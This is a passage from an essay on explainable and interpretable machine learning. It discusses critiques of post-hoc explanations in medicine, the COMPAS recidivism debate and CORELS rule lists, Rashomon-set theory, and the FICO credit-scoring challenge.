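Doctors fall between developers and lay people, since they know the subject well but usually not the model. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to provide trust, transparency or protection against bias in decisions about individual patients. One method they criticise is the heat map, a coloured saliency map. As Páez reports their argument, even the hottest area of an X-ray contains both useful and useless information, so the doctor has to guess what the model found there and may rely on what they already believe.

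Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the black box better. Like Rudin, they worry that the reasons given may not be faithful to the model, and they add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation. An inaccurate account of the model can also obstruct the investigation of a mistake.

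Babic and colleagues propose a different remedy from Rudin's. If a black box detects abnormal heart rhythms more accurately than a readable model, they would use the black box without an explanation and put more weight on clinical trials. Doctors already prescribe approved drugs without knowing much about the trials behind them. But when a model decides who gets a scarce treatment such as dialysis, Babic and colleagues would use a readable one even if it were somewhat less accurate, because a fair allocation needs clear reasons and procedures settled in advance. They also do not object to researchers using explanations to generate hypotheses to test.

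*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* replies mainly that explanations can help clinicians predict how a black box will behave, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions to patients. For the first claim, it cites an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations made people better at predicting how changes in the input would affect a model's output. A doctor who can predict this has some idea of how much weight to give the output.

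The claim about justification is supported by an argument rather than an experiment. Hospitals could combine an explanation of the output with information about who built the system, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. Together these might well justify relying on the system, but most of the justification seems to come from the reliability figures, which a hospital could supply without a surrogate.

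The paper also argues that critics apply a double standard, because human experts give biased explanations that often don't match how they reached their judgments, and medicine relies on them anyway. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect explanations, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a surrogate and the alternatives its critics actually propose, which are readable models and clinical trials.

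### Whether explanations help people notice errors

The best evidence for the medical defence comes from Senoner and colleagues (2024), who had radiologists look for lung lesions in chest X-rays with the help of an AI system. With heat maps as explanations, they were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than with the black box alone. Experts who had explanations were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

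This shows that explanations can help people notice errors, but not that the heat maps were faithful. A radiologist can look at the highlighted area and judge whether it contains a lesion, so a map might help just by directing attention to the right place. A judge given a re-arrest score can't check it this way, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. I would not expect the gain to carry over automatically to such predictions.

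The medical defence itself lists several studies with less encouraging results. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that placebo explanations, which gave no insight into the recommendation, could produce similar levels of reported trust to genuine ones. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that people and AI together sometimes performed worse with explanations than without. Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not reduce, and sometimes increased, automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's answer without checking it.

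Readable models have a similar problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people were less able to notice and correct a model's large mistakes when they could see how it worked than when it was a black box. Following a model's calculation evidently doesn't guarantee that people will question its answer, which is a problem for Rudin as well as for defenders of surrogates.

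*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) argues that explanation tools can be useful as long as people know how they fail and how to counter the effects. It suggests making doctors wait 30 seconds, or record their own judgment, before they see the AI's recommendation. It also accepts that researchers need to learn more about when explanations help. Given the placebo result, hospitals can't assume that users know how the tools fail just because they feel they understand.

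### Forming hypotheses and finding faults

Nick Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* defends such explanations only for scientists, who can check them against the world. Under Oh's principle of "bounded factivity", an explanation need only be true within openly stated limits. Scientists then gain insight by combining the explanation with expert knowledge and experiments.

Oh's one detailed case is a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Researchers have usually concentrated on the beta cells, which make insulin, but the explanations showed that the best model focused on other cell types and on nerve structures. The explanations also led the team to measure the distance from the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, to nearby fat cells. After allowing for age, sex and body mass index, the team found that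 the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells.

An error in the explanation would have done limited harm here, because the finding rests on the measurements. At worst, the team would have wasted time measuring something unimportant. Oh concedes that a single case is weak evidence and that the paper gives no way to measure an explanation's limits. The paper also does not address ethical questions.

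In June 2026, Oh and Helen Jin made the distinction more sharply in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Explaining an accurate model can be taken to suggest how a disease might work (the weak reading) or to establish how it does work (the strong reading). They accept the weak reading, provided outside evidence or theory makes the suggestion worth taking seriously, but reject the strong one even for a perfectly faithful explanation.

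One of their examples is a set of neural networks that DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Heat maps highlighted the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. To check whether the networks relied on these markers, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers differed between the hospitals that had supplied the positive and negative images, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The explanation was accurate and helped find the fault, but it revealed nothing about the disease. Someone who knew about X-rays had to recognise that a marker, unlike a shadow on the lung, was a bad reason for a diagnosis.

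More data won't always expose such a fault. If sick patients lay differently from healthy ones in every available hospital, a model could rely on their position and pass every test on those hospitals' images. To expose the fault, researchers would have to alter the images or find a ward where everyone lies the same way.

The most recent work raises a problem even for accurate explanations of single decisions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start with all the models that a user thinks the black box might be, then rule out those that don't fit one observed decision. They count an explanation of that decision as informative only if it further narrows the black box's possible predictions on other cases.

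They prove that several popular explanations fail this test when the possible models can be arbitrarily complicated. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but become informative if the user knows the tree is shallow. Suppose the clinic learns that a slightly longer journey would raise one patient's predicted risk. If the model could be jagged enough, the risk might drop again with one more minute of travel, so the clinic can't conclude anything about the next patient. To do so, it would need to know that the model is fairly simple or stable, which the explanation doesn't show.

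These theorems concern explanations of individual decisions, so they don't cover a student that imitates the whole model and has had its fidelity measured. Günther and colleagues think that the problem may not matter much for exploring data or debugging, but that it does matter in legal and safety-critical settings.

### Reasons for the person affected

A developer or scientist can test an explanation before relying on it, but a borrower who was refused a loan usually can't, and may not be able to interpret it either. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites an argument by Grote and Paulo that interpreting such explanations correctly takes a mix of statistical literacy and subject knowledge that lay people can't be assumed to have.

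The borrower also needs the bank's stated reason to be the real one. Fleisher writes that if a bank blames a refusal on low income, "it had better be true that this is what drove the decision", and hopes that explanation tools will help to meet this condition. But the argument from idealization shows only that people can understand a model through a partly false account, and the false part might be the reason the borrower is given.

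The medical defence gives a good illustration in a footnote. A manager turns down a proposal for lack of money, but is really worried about how the change would affect the manager's own role. Lack of money is still a good reason to reject the proposal. The trouble is that finding the money wouldn't change the decision. A borrower who raises their income because a surrogate wrongly blamed it could be refused again in just the same way, even if the bank gave the reason in good faith. (A company could also choose a misleading surrogate on purpose.)

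False reasons also make a decision harder to challenge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes between changing one's circumstances to get a better result and contesting the decision itself, for example because it relied on loan defaults in the applicant's neighbourhood. It finds LIME and counterfactual explanations of limited value for contesting. An applicant can hardly object to the use of neighbourhood data if the explanation mentions only their income.

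*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further, claiming that post-hoc explanations can't support a genuine challenge because they have "no formal relationship" to the reasoning behind the output. This is too sweeping. A surrogate's account of one person's case could pass Sullivan's second test, and anyone who can query the black box can check a counterfactual by running the model on it. If the bank confirms that the borrower would have qualified with $1,000 less debt, that statement is true of the model.

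Advice about what to change may still leave out what the borrower most needs to know. Sullivan points out that it can't include race or gender, even if one of them was the biggest factor in the decision. The borrower could then pay off the $1,000 and get the loan without learning that they had grounds for a complaint.

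## Predicting re-arrest: COMPAS and a three-rule list

COMPAS, too, became famous over the question of whether race lay behind a decision. Northpointe, the company that sells it (now called equivant), keeps the calculation secret. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of a new offence within two years. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county uses them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), the 137 questions include whether a parent ever went to jail, but not the defendant's race.

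### ProPublica's analysis

ProPublica obtained two years of COMPAS scores through a public records request and matched them to later arrests. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, it counted both medium and high scores as predictions of a new arrest. The table gives the results for black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
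| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

A medium or high score meant about the same for both groups, since roughly six in ten people who received one had a new arrest. Yet among people with no new arrest, black defendants were almost twice as likely to have received one. Both can be true because the groups had different arrest rates. Let $p$ be the share of a group with a new arrest, $v$ the share of flagged people with a new arrest, and $t$ the share of people with a new arrest whom the score had flagged. The share of people without a new arrest whom it flags is then

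$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times t.$$

The first factor is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so even a score with the same $v$ and $t$ for both groups would wrongly flag black defendants about 1.6 times as often as white defendants.

ProPublica also checked whether age and criminal record could account for the higher scores. It fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, to data on 6,172 defendants. The regression predicted whether a defendant had a medium or high score from their race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, type of charge, and whether they had a new arrest in the next two years. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new arrest, the published weights give an 18% chance of a medium or high score. For an otherwise identical black man, they give 26%. ProPublica's widely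 quoted figure that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score comes from this comparison and applies only to defendants of this kind. If both men had ten prior offences, the chances would be 76% and 84%, a relative difference of only 10%.

### A student that used race

Rudin regards this regression as a student of COMPAS that used race, and thinks ProPublica wrongly concluded that COMPAS used it too. Suppose, for example, that a secret score adds 2 points for people who say that a parent went to jail, and that 60% of one group and 30% of another say that one did. The first group would then score 0.6 points higher on average. A student without access to the answers would imitate the score better if it added 0.6 points for belonging to the first group, although the score itself doesn't use group membership.

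This account is a little unfair to ProPublica. The regression includes whether police arrested the person during the following two years, which COMPAS could not have used, so ProPublica can hardly have meant it as a copy of the formula. Its article also said that the questionnaire did not ask about race. Still, readers told that black defendants got higher scores even after "controlling for" age and record will easily conclude that race itself raised the score. The regression can't establish that, because ProPublica did not have most of the questionnaire answers.

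Rudin suggests that criminologists may already have identified this flaw. But Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), list five criticisms, and none is quite the same:

1. ProPublica tested the score on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe developed it for people on probation or parole.
2. It forced three risk categories into two.
3. It treated a difference in average scores as proof of bias.
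4. It ignored the accepted standards for testing bias.
5. It made too much of a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The complaint about average scores is the closest to Rudin's, but it is about what counts as bias, not what the formula contains. Flores and colleagues instead ask whether a given score predicts the same arrest rate for both groups. Among defendants with low scores, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants were arrested again. The rates were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores.

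ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replies to the company, not to the criminologists, though some of their complaints overlap. ProPublica says it studied people awaiting trial because Broward County mostly uses the score for them. It merged medium and high scores because Northpointe's manual says supervision agencies are more interested in both than in low scores. Counting only high scores made the disparity worse, with black defendants three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly rated high. ProPublica says it used the regression to look for a relationship between race and high scores, and that the other factors could not explain it. This defence is reasonable if the regression only summarises the scores, but it leaves open whether race or some unrecorded answer produced the gap.

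### Age and the missing answers

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out part of the COMPAS formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score as a weighted sum in which each additional year of age lowers the score by the same amount. People with no record before their current arrest should therefore have the lowest possible scores for their age, and those scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. Rudin and colleagues found a curve. Northpointe replied that the guide was an informal description, not a full technical account, which rather supports Rudin's complaint that outsiders cannot rely on what companies publish about secret models.

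The age curve matters because ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age groups, with 26-year-olds and 44-year-olds in the same group. If the black defendants in that group were younger on average, the weight on race would include some of the effect of age. After subtracting their estimate of the age curve, Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS "does not necessarily depend on race" except through age and criminal history. This does not rule out some other dependence on race. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use that feed into the score, and they accept that only the designers of COMPAS could check their hypotheses.

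In 2018 Tan, Caruana, Hooker and Lou proposed a method of auditing that they called distill-and-compare. They trained two transparent models on the same people, using the same inputs. One was a student that learned to reproduce the COMPAS scores, and the other learned to predict new arrests. Both were generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input:

$$\text{prediction} = f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{prior offences}) + \dots$$

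An auditor can plot the two age curves together on the same scale. If the student's curve is higher at age 22, COMPAS rates 22-year-olds as riskier than their arrests justify. The method needs only recorded scores, so it works even if the company won't let anyone query the model.

For COMPAS, their statistical test indicated that ProPublica's data probably lacked one or more inputs that the score uses. Rudin and colleagues raise the same problem as an objection to the audit. If age is correlated with unrecorded answers about work or drugs, the student's age curve will include the effect of those answers and misrepresent how COMPAS uses age. This objection seems right if the student is meant to describe the formula. It matters less for comparing scores with later arrests, because an auditor can still learn that people of a certain age get higher scores than their later arrests justify, without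 knowing which question is responsible.

### The three-rule list

One can also set the formula aside and ask whether courts need COMPAS at all. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm by Angelino, Rudin and others, produced this list from the Broward County data:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
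3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

(The last line is the default and doesn't count as a rule.)

Adam and Elena are invented defendants. Adam is 19 and has no prior offences. The first rule fits him, so the list predicts an arrest. Elena is 34 and has three prior offences. She is too old for the first two rules and has one offence too few for the third, so the list predicts no arrest. Many people will think this unjust, and Adam's lawyer could make a more specific argument against it than anyone could make against a COMPAS score of 7. The lawyer could point out that the list flags Adam only for being young and male, and that the prediction would change on his 21st birthday.

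ProPublica's counts imply that COMPAS was right about 4,716 of 7,214 defendants, or 65%. The 61% that ProPublica quotes is the share of people with medium or high scores who had a new arrest. Rudin reports that the list is equally accurate and makes both kinds of mistake at similar rates, which would put it at around 65% too. Both are only about 10 percentage points better than predicting "no arrest" for everyone, which would have been right 55% of the time.

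CORELS learned the list from arrest data, not from COMPAS scores, so the list is not a student of COMPAS and its accuracy doesn't show how COMPAS works. If both models are 65% accurate, the inequality from the first section allows them to agree on every defendant, or on as few as 30% if they never make a mistake about the same person. They may well rely on different information. Two of the three rules use prior offences, whereas Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS did not seem to depend strongly on criminal history. A judge who used the list to explain a COMPAS score would be making the same mistake that Rudin accuses ProPublica of making.

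To replace COMPAS, the list only has to be accurate, and it is easier to check and argue about. It would not necessarily be fairer, since Rudin, Wang and Coker found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

### How CORELS finds the list

CORELS searches for the rule list with the lowest size-penalised error, defined in the first section, in which each rule adds a penalty of $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.01$ and there are 7,214 training cases, an extra rule lowers the penalised error only if it reduces the number of mistakes by at least 73. A rule that applies to fewer than 73 people can't do that, so the algorithm can discard it without trying it. Suppose CORELS has already found a three-rule list with 35% error, which gives a penalised error of 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38. Any list with 38 or more rules has a penalty of at least 0.38, so it can't beat the three-rule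 list even if it makes no mistakes. CORELS uses theorems to rule out large parts of the search in this way. Together with fast methods for storing and comparing rules, they allowed it to find the best list for the Broward data in under a minute.

"Certifiably optimal" means that no other list of the permitted kind has a lower total on the training data. It doesn't guarantee good predictions about new people. The certificate is useful mainly when a list does badly, because it rules out a poor search as the cause. The analyst then knows that the problem is either the restriction to short lists or the data.

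### Objections on behalf of COMPAS

COMPAS's maker, equivant, has disputed the number of inputs. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), which addressed a different paper comparing COMPAS with simpler predictions, says that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The breakdown that Rudin and colleagues took from the documentation in 2020 partly supports this, listing 26 items behind the general score, plus two ages. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 25% of scores would then rest on at least one error, compared with 73% if each score used 130 entries. This weakens Rudin's argument about clerical mistakes, but the figure would still be lower for the three-rule list, at 3%, because it needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences.

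equivant also complained that the paper had no independent sample on which to validate its results. CORELS had a similar advantage, because it learned from Broward County arrests, whereas Northpointe's software scored these defendants before anyone knew what they would do. Flores and colleagues would add that the data cover people awaiting trial, for whom Northpointe did not design the score. The result is therefore good evidence that Broward County could replace COMPAS with a list of its own, but not that this list would work in Ohio. Rudin and colleagues do cite studies on several other datasets in which readable models predicted re-arrest as well as black boxes.

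Another difficulty is that the list only outputs yes or no, while COMPAS ranks people from 1 to 10. A court that wants to release the ten lowest-risk people in a group of fifty can't use the list. It could use a points score, and Rudin prints one with five items based on age and prior arrests, from an algorithm called RiskSLIM. A total of $s$ points corresponds to a probability of arrest within three years of

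$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-1)}},$$

which rises from 11.9% at $-1$ points to 50% at 1 point and 95.3% at 4.

### Why noise helps simple models

Re-arrest depends on many things that no questionnaire records, such as whether the person will find a job next spring. Rudin and several colleagues call this kind of unpredictability noise, and they have tried to show mathematically that it makes accurate simple models more likely to exist.

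Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, deal with the step from many good models to a simple one. They measure the size of a Rashomon set by the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models in the class whose average loss on the training data is within the chosen margin $\theta$ of the best. Imagine that someone picked $k$ models at random from the class and called them the simple ones. If the ratio is $r$, the chance that at least one of them is good is about

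$$1 - (1-r)^k.$$

With $r = 1\%$, 460 models would be enough for a 99% chance.

Nobody chooses simple models at random, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. Real ratios are also far smaller than 1%. Among decision trees of depth seven, the ratios they describe as large were around $10^{-37}$%, so a random sample would need more than $10^{39}$ trees.

Their more realistic theorem has two assumptions. The simple models must be spread through the complicated class, so that every good complicated model has a simple one within some distance $\delta$. The loss must also be smooth, meaning that moving a distance $\delta$ changes it by at most $K\delta$ for some constant $K$. If a complicated model is within $\theta - K\delta$ of the best loss, its simple neighbour is then within $\theta$ and belongs to the Rashomon set. A larger Rashomon set has room for a greater number of complicated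 models that are far apart, each with a different simple neighbour, so it contains more simple models.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about neighbours. Someone who knew that every good complicated model had a close and simple substitute would have little reason to doubt that accurate simple models exist. Semenova and colleagues point out that small trees can approximate larger ones, but they admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify for real data. Smoothness is also a problem, because a count of mistakes is not smooth in this sense when a tiny change in a risk estimate can turn a "no" into a "yes".

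They therefore also ran experiments on 38 datasets, estimating the Rashomon ratio by sampling trees and comparing five standard algorithms ranging from logistic regression to large ensembles. Wherever the ratio was large, all five performed within about five percentage points of one another, but they sometimes also performed alike when the measured ratio was small. Five points is also a large difference in predicting re-arrest, where COMPAS beats giving everyone the same answer by only ten.

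The earlier step, from noise to many good models, is the subject of Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. They describe it in four stages:

1. Noise in the outcomes makes a model's losses more variable.
2. Greater variability widens the likely gap between performance on the training data and on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this gap by testing on held-out data, and switches to a simpler class of models.
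4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good, so an even simpler one may do well.

A little algebra makes the first stage clearer. Suppose each yes/no outcome flips with probability $\rho$. A model with error $e$ then has error

$$e' = e + \rho(1-2e),$$

and the variance of its loss is $e'(1-e')$. For a model with 20% error, flipping 10% of outcomes raises the error to 26% and the variance from 0.16 to about 0.19. The same formula reveals a more direct effect. The gap between two models' errors shrinks by a factor of $1-2\rho$. If a quarter of outcomes flip, a gap of eight points becomes four, and a model that was outside a five-point margin is now inside it.

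For the third stage, Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets and found that the best tree depth fell. For the fourth, they measured the Rashomon ratio on 19 datasets and found it was larger in simpler model classes. They also prove this for decision trees when the leaves of good trees are right clearly more often than wrong and the data include enough useless features. Under these conditions, the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones as trees get deeper.

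They acknowledge that their argument rests mostly on experiments and may not extend to every measure of loss. With some measures, a single extreme case could determine which models count as good. The third stage also depends on what the analyst does and how much data there is. In the theorem behind the second stage, the gap shrinks as the number of cases grows. A complicated model that overfits when trained on 7,000 defendants might outperform a simple one when both are trained on seven million, even if the noise is the same.

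Rudin and colleagues reproduce a display of a large Rashomon set, the 1,365 best small decision trees for the COMPAS data. They present this as a choice for the user, who can pick a tree that fits what experts know or that treats groups more equally. But good models can disagree about individuals, so whether a defendant stays in jail could depend on which one the county happened to adopt. With a readable model, the defendant could at least find out that the choice of model had made the difference.

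### Problems with little noise

In the 2025 "Occam Dilemma" paper, Rudin uses these results against the statistician Leo Breiman, who argued that accurate models usually have to be complicated. Rudin replies that a dataset with a large Rashomon set will generally have no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, provided that there is enough noise and that simple models can approximate complicated ones well. Rudin relies on additive models with curves and on trees optimised by modern algorithms, and doesn't claim that linear models are good enough. A linear model has to add or subtract the same risk for every year of age, whereas the risk of re-arrest falls with age and then levels off. In Rudin's view, Breiman saw a trade-off because he compared black boxes with straight lines and with trees from his own 1984 algorithm, which often missed the best tree.

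The argument fails if the inputs determine the outcome exactly but in a complicated way. Suppose people answer 20 yes/no questions at random, and the outcome is "yes" whenever the number of yes answers is even. A tree that checks all 20 answers is always right, but it needs $2^{20}$ leaves, over a million. A tree that checks at most 19 is right only half the time, because the missing answer can always change the result. No small tree therefore comes close to the best model. But low noise doesn't always cause this problem. Rudin and colleagues note that almost any method can recognise handwritten digits, since the different digits are far enough apart.

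A fixed model's outputs contain no noise, so a small student might imitate COMPAS badly even though three rules can match its accuracy at predicting arrests. The main obstacle to imitating COMPAS may be missing data rather than its formula. Northpointe's documentation describes a fairly simple sum, but an outsider training a student would lack many of the questionnaire answers that go into it.

Noise also depends on what the data record. The three-rule list makes the same prediction for two men of the same age with the same number of prior offences, so any difference in whether they are re-arrested counts as noise. If the data also recorded who had a job waiting and who had stopped taking drugs, re-arrest might be easier to predict. A more complicated model might then beat the list, and the county would have to run the comparison again.

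## Credit scoring: accuracy and the duty to give reasons

Lenders keep fuller financial records on applicants than Broward County had on its defendants, and in the United States they must tell applicants why they were refused. Credit scoring therefore tests whether interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes on better data, and whether a surrogate model's reasons are adequate for the notice the law requires.

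### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), the company behind the best-known American credit score, set up the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and five universities. FICO released anonymous records of about 10,000 people who had applied to borrow against their homes. Entrants had 23 facts about each person, such as the average age of their accounts and how much of their credit limit they were using. They had to use these facts to predict whether the person would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account, as about half did.

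Rudin and Radin (2019), in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, write that the competition's goal was to create a complicated black box and explain how it worked. A team that included Rudin and was mostly from Duke University submitted a readable model instead. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) gives the team's reasons. Each of the 23 facts was already meaningful by itself, and most algorithms perform about equally well on such data, so the team saw no need to start with a black box. The team also doubted that it had given FICO what it needed, since a company might prefer to keep its model a "secret sauce", and thought FICO's customers would benefit more.

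### How the Duke model scores an applicant

The model resembles a traditional credit score, which groups related facts into subscales and then combines the subscales. The model has ten subscales, each using one to four facts. One covers the age of a person's accounts, for example, and another covers late payments.

The model first uses thresholds to turn each fact into points. Someone whose accounts average 40 months old gets one set of points for being at or below 48 months and another set for being at or below 69. Someone at 60 months gets only the second set. The points can't be negative, so having older accounts never raises the predicted risk. FICO had asked for this property, called monotonicity, for several of the facts. Without it, a bank could tell someone that their credit history was too long.

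Each subscale $k$ then adds up its points and converts the total into its own probability of default, $r_k$. The final layer combines the ten probabilities in the same way:

$$r_k = \sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_{j \text{ in } k} f_j(x_j)\Big), \qquad \text{risk} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k r_k\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $f_j(x_j)$ is the number of points for fact $j$, the $b$'s are constants, and the weights $w_k$ can't be negative. The model has the form of a small neural network, but each fact feeds into only one subscale, and a person can check every subscale separately.

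Chen and colleagues show the calculation for an applicant they call Demo 1, whose predicted risk is 95.2%. The subscales with the largest contributions $w_k r_k$ are late payments (1.973) and account age (1.947). The reasons given are the two biggest factors within each of these subscales. Two of the four reasons are that the accounts' average age is 48 months or less and that it is 69 months or less. A bank would sensibly merge these into one.

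If a bank refused everyone with a risk above 50%, removing either the account age or the late payments subscale alone would not have changed the decision on Demo 1. The applicant's risk of 95.2% corresponds to a total of about 2.99 before the final conversion. Without the account age subscale, the total is 1.04, which is still a risk of 74%. Without the late payments subscale, the risk is 73%, and without both it is 28%. The bank could truthfully name account age as a main reason for the refusal, but Demo 1 would be wrong to conclude that older accounts alone would have secured the loan.

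The team also produced short rules as summaries. One is that the model predicts high risk for all 700 people in the data whose external risk estimate is at most 63 and who are using at least 73% of their revolving credit. Such a rule matches the model's prediction for everyone it covers in the data. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a fuller account of the entry, reports that the shortest such rules averaged 2.9 conditions, although 4.7% of them covered fewer than ten people. Allowing two more conditions cut that share to 0.2%.

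These rules are meant to prevent a bank from refusing one person for having "too many accounts open" and then lending to somebody else with just as many. With the Duke model's list of factors this can still happen, because the second person may have a better record in other ways. The rules avoid it, at least among recorded applicants, but the team says the rules don't explain the model's computation. The rule above could cover an applicant whose score came mostly from late payments, which it doesn't mention. It would be a poor source for a legal notice, even though its predictions were all correct.

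### Accuracy and the prizes

The accuracy figures come from Rudin's slides, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* The slides also give the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Duke model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Best black box for accuracy (boosted trees) | 73% | |
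| Best black box for AUC (two-layer neural network) | | 0.80 |
| IBM's entry (six questions) | 71.8% | 0.62 |

The Duke model correctly classified roughly eight more people per thousand than the boosted trees did. *A Holistic Approach* found that difference statistically significant, but also found that every method improved when it received the thresholds instead of the original numbers, and that all the methods then performed much alike. This is good evidence that the model's readable form did not reduce accuracy here, but weaker evidence that it improved accuracy.

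IBM's AUC looks too low. If a model only answers yes or no and about half of the people default, its AUC should be close to its accuracy, so 71.8% accuracy should give an AUC of about 0.72. The two figures may come from different versions of the model or different calculations. The general criticism in *A Holistic Approach* still seems fair, because loan officers usually want a probability and IBM's rules ignored most of an applicant's credit history, including late payments.

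IBM nevertheless won first prize, because accuracy did not decide the contest. According to FICO, its team scored highest in a test of how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but couldn't see the model's prediction, and how quickly that person could get through them. Six questions are quick to read. A New York University team came second, and the Duke team received a separate recognition award after FICO's experts evaluated its model.

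Neither the test nor the awards measured whether a refused borrower could understand the reasons. IBM's prize-winning six-question model was readable too, so the contest looks less like a case of one team breaking the rules. FICO itself has written that a credit-scoring model can predict very well without being a black box.

### How far the result generalises

FICO's data suited a readable model because experts had already reduced each person's history to 23 meaningful numbers. One of them, the external risk estimate, is a risk score from another source, so the Duke model's readable calculation depends partly on a number whose own calculation the applicant can't see. The team repeated the exercise on a well-known set of German credit records, but two lending datasets can't support a claim about tabular data in general.

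Small decision trees have also done well on FICO's data. In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021) compared them with 100 boosted trees on seven datasets, including FICO's and three on re-arrest. They report that the small trees often matched the boosted trees' accuracy and sometimes beat it on new cases. On one split of the COMPAS data, a seven-leaf tree was right 68.9% of the time and a nine-leaf tree 69.6%.

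In the broadest recent comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets. The outcome was a number in 137 of the datasets and yes or no in the other 79. They counted four of the methods twice, once for each type of outcome. They tuned each method separately for each dataset and limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six, because deeper ones would be hard to read.

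Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up a curve for each input and sometimes for pairs of inputs, performed best at predicting numerical outcomes. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, with no statistically significant difference between their scores. Plain linear models were among the weakest. A bank predicting its loss on each loan therefore has good reason to try more than linear models before deciding that interpretable models are inaccurate.

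For yes/no outcomes, which include most lending decisions, EBMs did slightly better than the other methods and naive Bayes did badly, while the results of the rest overlapped. Billa and colleagues tried to predict the best method from properties of the data, such as the number of rows or the balance between yes and no, but mostly failed. They recommend trying several methods.

Billa and colleagues also found that optimal small trees were much smaller than ordinary ones, but slightly less accurate and about 100 times slower to train. This result is less favourable to optimal trees than that of McTavish and colleagues, perhaps because of how Billa and colleagues measured performance. Optimal-tree algorithms usually minimise the number of mistakes, but Billa and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that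 the model finds. When one answer is rare, the tree with the fewest mistakes may not have the highest F1 score.

The study includes no black boxes, so it doesn't test whether readable models are less accurate. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) includes a small but useful comparison of black boxes and simple models on seven datasets. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the possible answers. The last column is the difference between the best of three black boxes (a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network) and the better of the two simple models.

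| Task | Best black box | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit risk | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.015 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.751 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.016 |
| High or low income | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
| Spam | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.036 |
| Rating of a car | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.042 |
| Type of forest | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.098 |
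| Phase of a hand gesture | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.190 |

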